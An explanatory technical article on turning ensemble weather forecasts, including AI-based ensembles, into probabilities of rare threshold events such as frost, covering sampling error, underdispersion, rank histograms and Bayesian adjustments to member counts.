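# Turning ensemble forecasts into probabilities of rare threshold events

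## Ensembles, threshold events and forecast probabilities

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts for the same time and place, made by running a weather model many times with small differences between the runs. Each forecast in the set is called a member. Weather services use ensembles to estimate how uncertain a forecast is and how likely an event is. To get the probability of frost tonight, a forecaster usually divides the number of members in which the temperature drops to freezing by the total number of members.

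Counting members works less well for rare events. On a mild night, every member may stay above freezing, so the count gives a zero probability of frost, although frost occasionally follows such a forecast. How far the coldest member stays above freezing and how much the members disagree are still informative. Meteorologists and statisticians have developed several ways to use this information to estimate a small but usable probability.

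### Why forecasters run a model many times

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two states that differ only slightly today can develop into quite different weather several days from now. Because observations do not cover the whole atmosphere, a forecast has to start from an estimate of its present state, called the analysis, which is always slightly wrong. The model then adds its own errors because its grid is too coarse for single clouds or gusts and it has to approximate their effects. A single run therefore shows one possible future, with no indication of how wrong it may be. Forecasters estimate this uncertainty by running the model from several plausible starting points, and these runs are the members of an ensemble. According to the UK Met Office's *Understanding ensemble forecasting*, forecasters can be more confident in the forecast when the members stay close together than when they scatter.

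The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction have run ensembles as part of their daily forecasting since 1992. According to ECMWF's *Part V* (2026), the ensemble volume of its model documentation, the centre varies both the starting state and the model. It obtains 50 starting states by repeating the analysis 50 times, each time adding random noise to the observations about as large as their estimated errors. ECMWF's experiments indicate that this procedure does not yet capture every source of starting error, so the centre adds perturbations built from singular vectors, the patterns of starting error that grow fastest over the next 48 hours. During the run it also varies 27 elements in the model's approximations of processes such as convection, cloud, radiation and turbulence.

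The ensemble uses singular vectors because its 50 perturbed members can sample only a few of the model atmosphere's roughly one billion dimensions. Perturbations in random directions could easily miss those in which errors grow quickly. The members might then agree closely because the perturbations were badly chosen, and a forecaster could not tell this from predictable weather by looking at the output. A low probability from a tightly clustered ensemble may be misleading for the same reason.

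One member, the control, starts from the unperturbed analysis and uses the unperturbed model. Averaged over many forecasts, the control is more skilful than each perturbed member, but on any given day a perturbed member may be the better forecast. ECMWF's user guide *Medium Range Ensemble* asks users to treat the control as one equally valid member rather than as the "real" forecast. The Met Office likewise treats its members as equally likely, the assumption that makes it reasonable to estimate probabilities by counting them. It adds that an ensemble samples forecast uncertainty on the assumption that the model is perfect, although all models have errors.

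### Ensemble sizes in 2026

Every extra member needs more computing time, so a centre has to trade the number of members against the detail of each run. ECMWF runs its medium-range ensemble, which reaches 15 days ahead, on a grid of about 9 km. Its sub-seasonal ensemble, which reaches 46 days ahead, has a coarser grid but twice as many perturbed members. The Met Office uses less computing for its UK ensemble by starting three new members every hour and pooling those from the last six hours, so the oldest members are a few hours out of date (Mylne, 2025).

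Artificial intelligence has eased this trade-off. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather data how one state of the atmosphere follows another, and it forecasts without solving the physical equations step by step. ECMWF put its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into daily operation alongside its physics-based one on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025) and replaced the first version with a second on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). In *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, which describes the 2025 version, ECMWF reported that one forecast took under a minute on a single graphics processor and that the AI ensemble beat the physics-based one on most measures of accuracy and reliability in the medium range.

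The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) also runs an AI ensemble, AIGEFS, alongside its physics-based Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS). AIGEFS members differ because they start from the perturbed states used for GEFS members and use different sets of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training (NOAA, 2025). A 16-day AIGEFS forecast takes about 9% of the computing that GEFS needs at the same resolution. NOAA also combines the two ensembles into a hybrid, HGEFS, which consistently outperforms either ensemble alone, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* page. In August 2026, Google released WeatherNext 3, a global AI ensemble that it describes as experimental, and it tells users to defer to official warnings (Google, 2026).

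The table gives the number of members in each system, including the control where there is one.

| Centre | Ensemble | Kind of model | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | medium-range, 15 days | physics | 51 |
| ECMWF | sub-seasonal, 46 days | physics | 101 |
| ECMWF | AIFS ENS, 15 days | AI | 51 |
| NOAA | GEFS | physics | 31 |
| NOAA | AIGEFS, 16 days | AI | 31 |
| NOAA | HGEFS, 10 days | physics and AI | 62 |
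| Google | WeatherNext 3, 15 days | AI | 64 |
| Met Office | global and UK ensembles | physics | 18 each |

The AI ensembles have so far had no more than about 60 members, although they need little enough computing to run with hundreds. Pooling ensembles from several centres also provides more members. Thirteen global centres send their ensembles to a shared research archive called TIGGE. Lock, Fuentes, Matsueda and colleagues note in *TIGGE at 20* (2026) that no two systems represent uncertainty in exactly the same way, so a pooled ensemble also samples some of the differences between models.

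### From a temperature to a yes-or-no event

Each member forecasts continuous quantities such as temperature, wind speed and rainfall, but many decisions depend on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether there will be frost or whether a river will top its bank. A threshold event is an outcome defined by a quantity crossing a fixed value. To define one, a forecaster has to specify the quantity, the threshold, the place and the time window. For example, "frost tonight" is too vague, but "the lowest air temperature at this station between 18:00 and 06:00 is 0 °C or below" is precise enough that anyone with the station's record can later check whether it happened.

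The probability depends on exactly how the event is defined. A temperature of 0 °C or below at some time in the night is at least as likely as 0 °C or below at exactly 06:00. Grass and road surfaces can freeze while the air at thermometer height stays above zero. A model value that represents a 9 km by 9 km square may be a poor guide to the temperature at a station in a valley bottom.

The choice of threshold matters just as much. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a US consortium that trains forecasters, advises them to use the thresholds at which users or warning services act, and gives the freezing temperature as a common example from industry and agriculture. UCAR's training page *Probability of Exceedance and Occurrence* describes a customer who wants to know the chance of more than 6.35 mm of rain, when the forecaster has maps only for 2, 5, 10 and 25 mm. Those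 maps show only that the chance is between 50% and 90%.

Once the event is defined, each ensemble member either forecasts it or does not. The raw fraction is the share of uncorrected members in which the event happens, read as its probability. In a Met Office example, 6 of 24 members have more than 5 mm of rain at a location, which gives a 25% chance. UCAR does the same calculation with 7 of 25 members and gets 28%. The raw fraction ignores how close each member came to the threshold, so a member with a minimum of 0.1 °C and a member with a minimum of 8 °C both count as "no frost". UCAR also notes that the weather may fall outside the range of all the members.

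### Distributions and what makes them good

The simplest probability for an event is its base rate, which is its long-run frequency at that place and season and requires no weather model. A station that recorded frost on 30 of 600 April nights has an April base rate of 5% for frost. A forecast should do better than the base rate, but where the ensemble members provide little information, the base rate is a natural fallback.

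A predictive distribution is a probability distribution for the quantity being forecast. It assigns a probability to every range of temperatures, including ranges that contain no ensemble members. Statisticians often describe it by its cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the quantity is x or lower. The probability of a minimum temperature at or below 0 °C is then F(0).

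For temperature the usual first choice is the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Two numbers fix it, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, whose square is the variance. The cumulative normal distribution, written Φ, gives the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at or below z:

Φ(z) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−t²/2) dt, integrated over all t from −∞ to z.

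For any other mean and standard deviation, one first expresses the threshold as a number of standard deviations from the mean:

P(T ≤ x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ).

Suppose the predictive distribution for tonight's minimum is normal with a mean of 6 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The 4 °C threshold is one standard deviation below the mean, so the probability of a minimum at or below it is Φ(−1), about 16%. For 2 °C, the probability is Φ(−2), about 2.3%. Because the probability falls quickly as the threshold moves further below the mean, a modest error in the standard deviation can change a small probability severalfold.

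Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If a service forecasts a 10% chance of frost on many nights, frost should occur on about one in ten of them. A single night cannot show whether a forecast was calibrated, so the Met Office judges probability forecasts only over large sets.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Forecasting the base rate every night is calibrated in the long run but doesn't help distinguish dangerous nights from safe ones. Such forecasts lack sharpness, which measures how concentrated a predictive distribution is. A distribution that places tonight's minimum temperature within about a degree is sharper than one that spans ten degrees. Sharpness is valuable only together with calibration, since a narrow distribution in the wrong place is overconfident.

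Ensembles are often underdispersed, meaning that their members spread too little compared with the actual forecast errors. In an ensemble with the right spread, the typical distance between the members and their mean matches, over many forecasts, the typical distance between that mean and the observed value. If the members usually scatter by 1 °C around their mean and the mean usually misses by 2 °C, the ensemble is underdispersed and will give too little probability to outcomes far from its mean. An ensemble can also be biased, for instance by forecasting temperatures that are too high at a particular station night after night.

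Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, attribute both faults to model errors and an inappropriate distribution of starting conditions. They review a remedy called post-processing, the statistical correction of model output using past forecasts and observations. They consider it worthwhile however sophisticated the model is, though improving calibration sometimes reduces sharpness.

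### Three scores

A score condenses the quality of probability forecasts into one number. With the sign conventions here, lower is better for all three.

The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events. For N forecasts with probabilities pᵢ and outcomes oᵢ, where oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A 20% forecast therefore has a squared error of 0.04 when the event does not occur and 0.64 when it does.

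For a single forecast p with outcome o, the logarithmic score is

logarithmic score = −[o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p)].

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so it is infinite if that probability was zero. If the forecast is a probability distribution for a continuous quantity, the score uses the probability density at the observed value instead.

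The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also judges a whole predictive distribution. For a distribution F and an observed value y,

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx, integrated over all x,

where 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. It is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. The result is in the units of the quantity itself, and for a forecast that consists of one definite value it is just the absolute error: a flat forecast of 3 °C on a night that reaches 1 °C has a CRPS of 2 °C. Forecasters use the CRPS to build forecasts as well as to judge them. As Vannitsem and colleagues describe, a common form of post-processing chooses the coefficients of its correction so as to optimise this score on past cases.

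### A night with ten members

A small example, invented for illustration, puts these definitions to work. Ten members forecast tonight's minimum air temperature at one station, in °C:

1.1, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.2, 3.6, 4.5.

Their mean is 2.6 °C. The squared differences from the mean sum to 9.0, and dividing by nine, one fewer than the number of members, gives a sample variance of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 °C. The event is a minimum of 0 °C or below. No member is that cold, so the raw fraction is zero, but the coldest member is only 1.1 °C above freezing, and temperature forecast errors of that size are not unusual. What probability should the forecaster give?

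## Counting members, and why the count can be wrongly zero

If none of an ensemble's ten members forecasts frost, counting members gives a frost probability of zero, but few forecasters would believe that frost is impossible that night. A fruit grower who would lose the year's crop to one frost needs to know whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten.

A count of zero can be wrong because ten members are too few to include an unlikely outcome that a larger ensemble would include. It can also be wrong because every member is too warm or the members are too alike, and then even a thousand members could give zero. These faults need different corrections, and a forecaster can usually tell them apart using an archive of past forecasts.

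### Marking the members

If a forecaster marks the members in which the event happens and finds k of them among m, then

raw fraction = k/m.

On the example night, k = 0 and m = 10. The arithmetic is trivial, but marking the members involves several choices, which on a marginal night can change the count from zero.

If frost at any time in the night counts, the forecaster needs each member's lowest temperature over the whole night. Suppose one member of ten freezes only at 03:00 and another only at 06:00. The raw fraction is 10% at each hour but 20% for the night. The forecaster cannot work out the 20% from the two hourly fractions alone, because they would be the same if a single member stayed frozen from 03:00 to 06:00. *Consideration of Probability*, a page of ECMWF's user guide, gives a similar example. With a 40% chance of rain in one period and 20% in the next, the chance of rain in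 either can be anything from 40% to 60%. ECMWF advises counting the members in which the event happens at least once. Even that count can be too low if the forecaster has temperatures only every six hours, because a member's lowest stored value may be well above the lowest it reached, and the count then misses some of the model's frosts.

The forecaster also has to estimate the temperature at the station from the model's grid values. For their tests at 130 UK sites, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, took the temperature at the nearest land grid point and corrected it for the height difference between grid point and site. For ECMWF's ensembles they used a fixed correction of 0.65 °C per 100 m. If the station in the example stood 200 m above the model's terrain, this would lower all ten members by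 1.3 °C. The coldest would fall to −0.2 °C and the next coldest to 0.3 °C, so the raw fraction would become 10%. Because the correction uses only heights, not past forecast errors, the result is still a raw fraction in the sense used here.

The probability of an event occurring somewhere in a district is also higher than at a single station. ECMWF gives the example of a 70% risk of heavy rain somewhere in Belgium and a 10% risk at Brussels Airport.

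Services differ on whether an event includes the threshold itself. The freezing chart in ECMWF's *Probabilities* covers temperatures below 0 °C, whereas the event in the example is 0 °C or below. The Met Office's post-processing system, IMPROVER, computes the share of members that exceed each threshold, so one minus its figure for 0 °C is the share at or below freezing. Including the threshold or not hardly ever changes the member count, because models calculate temperatures to many decimal places and almost never produce exactly zero. Stations commonly report to a tenth of a degree, though, so a reading of 0.0 °C is ordinary. The safest choice is the inequality that the forecaster will later apply to the station's record.

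Maps can hide the difference between no members and a few. On one temperature map that UCAR uses for training, the white areas represent anything from 0 to 10%. With 26 members, two could forecast the event in a white area and the reader could not tell.

### What the count assumes

The raw fraction is a sensible estimate of the probability only if the members and the real weather behave like draws from one distribution. Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012), in *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles*, call this property statistical consistency. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, discuss the closely related idea of exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In the frost example, someone could write the ten forecast minima and the observed minimum on eleven cards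 and shuffle them, every night for years. If the members are exchangeable with reality, nobody could use the numbers to pick out the observation more often than by guessing.

Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2018), in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*, set out the statistics of counting for the related field of event attribution. Researchers there run a climate model with and without human greenhouse gas emissions and compare how often an extreme event happens in each set of runs. Paciorek and colleagues point out that k/m, the fraction of runs in which the event happens, needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution and approaches the probability in the model's own climate as m grows. They call it a "strong assumption" that the runs also sample the real distribution of weather.

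### Too few members

Suppose for now that the assumption holds and that the chance of frost tonight is p. Each member then freezes with probability p, independently of the others, so k follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = [m! / (k! (m − k)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

The count is zero only if all m members stay above freezing, which has the probability

P(0) = (1 − p)ᵐ.

For an event with a 1% chance, the probability that no member shows it is about 90% with 10 members, 60% with 50 and 37% with 100. It is 83% for an 18-member ensemble like the Met Office's and 53% for the 64 members of WeatherNext 3. A forecaster needs at least 299 members for a 95% chance that one or more of them freezes, because 0.99ᵐ first falls below 0.05 at m = 299. None of the operational ensembles described earlier is close to that size.

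Seeing the event in one member is also much less than estimating its probability. The standard error of k/m is √(p(1 − p)/m). Divided by p, it gives the error relative to the quantity that the forecaster wants to know:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(mp)).

For small p, the relative standard error is close to 1/√(mp), where m is the number of members, so it depends on mp, the expected number of members that freeze. With 50 members and p = 1%, the expected number is half a member, and the standard error is 1.4 times the probability. Halving the error takes four times as many members, a rate of improvement that *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (2025) describes as slow. A relative error of 10% at p = 1% would take 9,900 members.

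*Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) gives an example from an AI system that forecasts several weeks ahead. With 8 members, the estimated probability of a 5% event has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. The paper estimates that resolving a 1% event at all takes on the order of 100 members. This is a minimum, because even in a perfect ensemble of 100, no member would show the event more than a third of the time.

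The table lists these quantities. Its last column gives the largest p still compatible, at the 95% level, with no member having the event.

| Members | Smallest non-zero fraction | Chance of a zero count if p = 5% | Chance of a zero count if p = 1% | Standard error if p = 1% | 95% upper limit after a zero count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 59.9% | 90.4% | 3.1 times p | 26% |
| 50 | 2% | 7.7% | 60.5% | 1.4 times p | 5.8% |
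| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 36.6% | 1.0 times p | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.33% | under 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.6 times p | 1.0% |

With m members, the smallest non-zero fraction is 1/m, so a 50-member count can give 0% or 2% but never 1%. Such a count can't reliably distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 1.5% risk, however good the model is.

The upper limit comes from solving (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05 for p, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

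For the example night, the 95% upper limit on the chance of frost is 26%. If the true chance were higher than that, all ten members would have stayed above freezing less than 5% of the time. With more than about 30 members, 3/m is a good approximation to the limit, where m is the number of members. The limit does not mean there is a 95% probability that the chance of frost is below 26%, because that claim would require a prior view of how likely different values of the chance are. Paciorek and colleagues make the same distinction, and they recommend confidence intervals partly because some kinds still work when the count is zero. A zero can be especially awkward in their field because if the event never happens in the runs without emissions, the estimated ratio of its probability with emissions to its probability without them is infinite.

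An upper limit of 26% is too loose to help the fruit grower much, and like the raw fraction, it doesn't depend on how close the members came to freezing.

Even a perfect ensemble will sometimes give a zero count before a frost. Suppose the chance of frost is 1% on 500 nights and 10% on another 500, and each night's ten members are drawn from the right distribution. Zero counts occur on about 452 nights in the first group and 174 in the second. Frost follows on 1% of the 452 and 10% of the 174, or about 22 of the 626 nights, so a "0%" forecast precedes frost 3.5% of the time. With fifty members, the figure would be 1.1%. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes the same effect in reliability diagrams, which plot how often an event happened after each possible count. Small ensembles look overconfident in these diagrams even when their members are consistent with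 reality, particularly when the weather is hard to predict.

AI models take little compute to run, which makes much larger ensembles possible. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) used a very large AI ensemble to forecast the summer of 2023. For events two and three standard deviations from the mean, hundreds of members met or exceeded the real values, which came from ERA5, a reanalysis (a gridded reconstruction of past weather). An ensemble this large nearly eliminates sampling error, though not other kinds of error.

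### Faults that more members cannot remove

An infinite ensemble would have no sampling error, but its raw fraction would still equal the probability in the model's world, not the real one. Paciorek and colleagues list several reasons why the two differ, including uncertain parameter values and the difficulty of describing a complex physical system with equations. Members of one ensemble mostly share these faults. If the grid is too coarse for the valley where cold air collects at night, the valley will be missing from every member, however large the ensemble.

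Suppose the previous section's underdispersed ensemble has a spread of 1 °C and a typical error of 2 °C, both standard deviations of normal distributions. If the threshold lies 2 °C below the mean, the raw fraction approaches Φ(−2), about 2.3%, as the ensemble grows, but the true probability is Φ(−1), about 16%. For a threshold 3 °C below the mean, the raw fraction approaches Φ(−3), or 0.13%, and the true probability is Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%. The raw fraction is too low by a factor of about 7 in the first case and about 50 in the second, and the factor is larger for rarer events.

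Bias has a similar effect. If the spread is right at 1 °C but every forecast is 1 °C too warm, the raw fraction for a threshold 2 °C below the ensemble mean still settles at 2.3%, and the real probability is again 16%. For frost forecasts, a warm bias is more dangerous than a cold one. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues compared three-day forecasts with temperatures at UK sites from November 2024 to January 2025. ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles both tended to be too warm, mostly giving too little probability to temperatures below a given threshold. The Met Office's UK ensemble instead gave slightly too much probability to both the cold and the warm extremes.

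ECMWF tells its users that low forecast probabilities are often too low and high ones often too high. This is the pattern one would expect from underdispersion, though small ensembles also contribute to it.

### Rank histograms

Forecasters use a rank histogram to look for bias and underdispersion. For each past forecast, they sort the m members from lowest to highest and note where the observation falls. It can lie below all the members, between two neighbouring members, or above them all, which makes m + 1 possible ranks. They break ties at random. After many forecasts, they plot how often each rank occurred.

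If the members and the observation are exchangeable, each rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. A U shape, with too many observations in the two outermost ranks, suggests underdispersion (too little spread). Too much spread gives a dome, because the observation nearly always falls in the middle ranks. A slope suggests bias. If too many observations fall in the low ranks, for example, the members tend to be too warm.

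Even with a perfect ensemble of m members, the observation falls below every member with probability 1/(m + 1) and above every member with the same probability, so it falls outside the ensemble's range in 2 of m + 1 cases. For ten members, that is 2 in 11, or 18%. Over many nights, the observed minimum will be colder than all ten members about 9% of the time. On the example night, frost would require a minimum more than a degree below the coldest member, so 9% is too high as a forecast of frost. Still, it is common for the weather to fall outside the range of a small ensemble.

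Forecasters often summarize the histogram by its coverage, the share of observations that fall within the range of the members. A perfect ensemble of m members would have a coverage of (m − 1)/(m + 1), called the nominal coverage.

A well-known early example comes from the University of Washington, which ran a five-member regional ensemble over the Pacific Northwest in 2000. All five members used the same model but started from different analyses, three of which came from the same US centre. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) compared the ensemble's 48-hour temperature forecasts with station readings on 39 days between late April and the end of June. The range of the five members should have contained 66.7% of the readings but contained 28.7%. The range averaged only 2.55 °C wide,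 about the same as the ensemble mean's average error of 2.49 °C.

Bias was not the main problem, since coverage rose only to 31.1% when Gneiting and colleagues corrected each member for its past bias. For sea-level pressure, the same correction lowered coverage from 53.9% to 40.7%, because removing the members' individual biases pulled them closer together. They instead proposed a regression method, EMOS, which adjusts the mean and the spread together.

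A five-member ensemble from 2000 is weak evidence about modern ensembles, but more recent ones also miss their nominal coverage at weather stations. The closest comparison is in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (Lakatos, 2026), which examined ECMWF's 50-member, two-day-ahead temperature forecasts for German stations in 2016. Observed coverage at 69 stations was 58.1%, against a nominal 96.1%. Observations therefore fell outside the range of all 50 members in about 42% of cases, compared with 4% for a perfect ensemble. Lakatos interpolated the forecasts to the stations from an archive with a half-degree grid, a spacing of tens of kilometres, so some of the misses reflect the coarse archive and not the ensemble.

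| Ensemble | Members | Quantity | Nominal coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington, 2000 | 5 | temperature | 66.7% | 28.7% |
| ECMWF, 2016 | 50 | temperature | 96.1% | 58.1% |
| COSMO/ICON, in a 2025 dataset | 20 | wind | 90.5% | 67.9% |
| *Vernier*, 2026 | 64 | wind speed | 96.9% | 85.8% |

The third row comes from *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025), which covers 169 stations and models with grids fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. The fourth comes from *Vernier* (2026), an AI system for surface weather at a scale below one kilometre. Vernier's temperature histogram was nearly flat, with slightly raised ends. Its wind speed errors were mostly on one side: the observation was below all 64 members in 11.6% of cases, against an expected 1.5%, and above all of them in 2.6%.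 An ensemble can therefore be nearly right for one quantity and badly wrong for another, so good results for one are not evidence about the other.

The ensembles that ECMWF ran in 2025 have the same problem with wind. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, checked 50 members each of its physics-based and AI ensembles against readings from 9,246 stations worldwide between September and November of that year. They found both strongly underdispersive, with U-shaped rank histograms. The physics-based ensemble's histogram was somewhat flatter, and both improved at longer lead times as their members spread apart. On the CRPS, the raw forecasts of both did worse than a simple forecast made from the 50 most recent observations at each station, so the raw fraction at a station can be a worse guide than the recent record. After statistical correction, both ensembles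 beat that simple forecast for well over a week ahead.

How underdispersed an ensemble looks also depends on the data used to check it. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) built an AI ensemble that works directly from raw observations and measured its spread-skill ratio, the spread of the members divided by the typical error of their mean. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and values below 1 indicate underdispersion. The ratio averaged 0.96 against the gridded ERA5 data, over six weather variables and ten days, but lay between 0.84 and 0.93 for temperature at weather stations. The researchers attribute the lower ratio at stations to the last stage of their system, which converts the gridded forecast to station values without adding any randomness. A station's temperature varies for reasons that a grid box cannot represent. Unless the system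 accounts for this variation, the members will be too similar at the station even if their spread is right for the box. The spread is therefore harder to get right for an event such as frost at a thermometer.

### Finding the cause in an archive

A forecaster with a few years of past forecasts and the station's record can check which fault lies behind the zero counts. The check compares how often frost followed a zero count with how often it would have done so for a perfect ensemble of the same size on the same nights. The comparison is needed because even a perfect ensemble can miss frost if it is small. In the 1,000-night example, frost followed 3.5% of the perfect ten-member ensemble's zero counts, purely because the ensemble was small.

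If the ten forecast minima and the observed minimum on a given night are exchangeable, as if drawn from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the lowest. So among the nights in the archive when exactly one of the eleven values was at or below 0 °C, that value should be the observation on one night in eleven. Those are all the nights when frost followed a zero count. On the remaining nights, one member froze and the station did not. The rule holds however much the chance of frost, p, varies from night to night, so the forecaster never has to estimate it.

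Suppose the archive contains 220 such nights. With a perfect ensemble, the observation would be the only frozen value on about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the record has 23, the size of the ensemble is enough to explain how often the zero counts were wrong, and more members would help. If it has 50, sampling cannot explain the difference, and a larger ensemble from the same model would keep missing frosts. A count well below 20 would suggest that the members are too cold. The standard deviation of 4 assumes that the nights are independent, which is not quite true because a cold spell can produce several in a row. With 50 members, the expected share drops to one night in 51, so the forecaster needs a much longer record or pooled data from several similar stations.

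The archive should also come from one version of the model. ECMWF upgraded both its physics-based and AI ensembles on the same day in May 2026, so an archive that spans that date mixes ensembles with different faults.

If there are too many missed frosts, the shape of the rank histogram can help explain why. Observations clustered in the low ranks point to a warm bias, which shifting the members can correct. A U shape points to too little spread. If the histogram is flat but the archive still has too many missed frosts, the fault may be confined to the clear, calm nights when frost occurs, and data from ordinary nights may hide it.

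Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat rank histogram, and that a U shape can come from biases that change with the conditions. For example, if a model is too warm in winter and too cold in summer, too many observations will fall at both ends of the histogram over a whole year, even if the model's spread is right in every season. Errors in the observations also raise the ends. Some researchers allow for this by adding random noise of about the same size to the members before ranking, although Gneiting and colleagues found that this made almost no difference in the Washington data.

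Drawing separate histograms for different conditions avoids much of this problem, provided the forecaster sorts the nights by something other than the members, such as season or the cloud cover observed the evening before. A histogram of only the nights with a zero count would be misleading even for a perfect ensemble. Selecting nights on which no member froze favours nights on which the members happened to come out warm, so the observation will tend to rank low and the ensemble will appear to have a warm bias that it does not have.

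Splitting the archive also leaves fewer nights for each histogram. With 50 members and 300 nights, each of the 51 ranks would contain about six nights, so chance could easily create or hide a U shape. Merging neighbouring ranks into about ten wider bins reduces this chance variation. For frost, the forecaster should keep the lowest bin narrow enough to show how often the station was colder than nearly all the members.

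## Adjusting the count or running more members

If the archive shows that frost occurs after forecasts with no frost members about as often as it would for a perfect ensemble of the same size, the ensemble's main fault is that it is small. The forecaster can then still use the member count, with an adjustment. An adjusted formula turns zero frost members out of ten into a small probability without extra computing. Counting more forecasts, from neighbouring grid points, earlier runs or a much larger ensemble, adds information but requires more computing or further assumptions.

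### Ranking the threshold among the members

Engineers who design dams and sea walls faced this problem long before ensemble forecasting existed. In a 50-year record of river levels, no year exceeds the highest one, but a higher flood is possible. Engineers therefore give each value in a sorted sample a probability between 0 and 1, but never equal to either. They call it a plotting position because they used it to plot the sample on a graph.

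The derivation starts from n independent values drawn from one distribution. Let Pᵢ be the chance that a new value from the same distribution falls at or below the i-th smallest. Pᵢ is at most p exactly when at least i of the n values lie in the lowest fraction p of the distribution. From this, Mackay and Jonathan, in *Sampling Properties and Empirical Estimates of Extreme Events*, obtain a Beta distribution for Pᵢ with parameters i and n − i + 1, whatever the shape of the original distribution. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1) and its mean is a/(a + b). The mean of Pᵢ is therefore i/(n + 1). The median rarely has a simple exact formula, but an approximation named after the statistician John Tukey is close:

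median of Pᵢ ≈ (i − 1/3)/(n + 1/3).

To use this for frost, the forecaster treats the 0 °C threshold as one more value in the sample. If k of the m members are at or below 0 °C, the threshold has rank i = k + 1 among n = m + 1 values. Substituting these gives

P(frost) ≈ (k + 2/3)/(m + 4/3).

On the example night, with k = 0 and m = 10, the result is 0.667/11.333, or 5.9%. The exact median is 1 − 0.5^(1/11), or 6.1%.

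*Probability plotting positions/estimators* (Summerscales, 2016) lists thirteen plotting-position formulas, twelve of which depend only on the rank and the sample size. For the example night, those twelve give probabilities from 4.5% to 9.1%. Mackay and Jonathan favour the median because converting a probability into a return period, the average time between events, preserves the median but not the mean. For the largest value in a sample, the median return period is 44% longer than the one calculated from i/(n + 1).

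A forecaster needs the mean, however. If the chance of frost is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, frost will occur on 11% of such nights, the average of the two. For the example night, the mean is 1/12, or 8.3%.

The derivation also treats the freezing point, which is a fixed temperature, as a draw from tonight's distribution. This amounts to assuming, before looking at the members, that the chance of frost is as likely to be 90% as 1%, which is implausible for a rare event.

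### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statistics makes this assumption explicit and lets the forecaster change it. The forecaster starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely different values of the chance of frost, p, are before the members are known. The forecaster then multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed count to get the updated distribution, or posterior.

The Beta distribution is convenient as a prior because the posterior is then another Beta distribution. The binomial probability of k frozen members is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(m − k), and a Beta prior with parameters α and β is proportional to p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1). Their product is proportional to

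p^(k + α − 1) (1 − p)^(m − k + β − 1),

a Beta distribution with parameters k + α and m − k + β. Its mean is the probability of frost:

P(frost) = (k + α)/(m + α + β).

The prior works like adding α + β imaginary members, α of which freeze. With α = β = 1, every value of p is equally likely beforehand, and the formula becomes (k + 1)/(m + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 8.3% for the example night, the same as the mean from the ranking method, because both make the same assumption. The Jeffreys prior, α = β = 1/2, favours values of p near 0 and 1 and gives 4.5%.

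As α and β shrink towards zero, the formula approaches the raw fraction, and nearly all of the prior's weight moves towards probabilities of 0 and 1. Katz and Ehrendorfer (2004), in *Bayesian approach to decision making using ensemble weather forecasts*, therefore concluded that the raw fraction suits only someone who believes the forecasts are nearly perfect. They objected similarly to the "fictitious ensemble" method, in which a forecaster imagines an extra member to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1, because it still assumes a highly skilful system. Splitting one imaginary member equally between frost and no frost gives the Jeffreys estimate.

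Among the more plausible priors, Katz and Ehrendorfer include one that peaks near the event's base rate. To centre a prior on a base rate b and give it the weight of s members, the forecaster sets α = sb and β = s(1 − b). The estimate is then a weighted average of the raw fraction and the base rate:

P(frost) = [m/(m + s)] × (k/m) + [s/(m + s)] × b.

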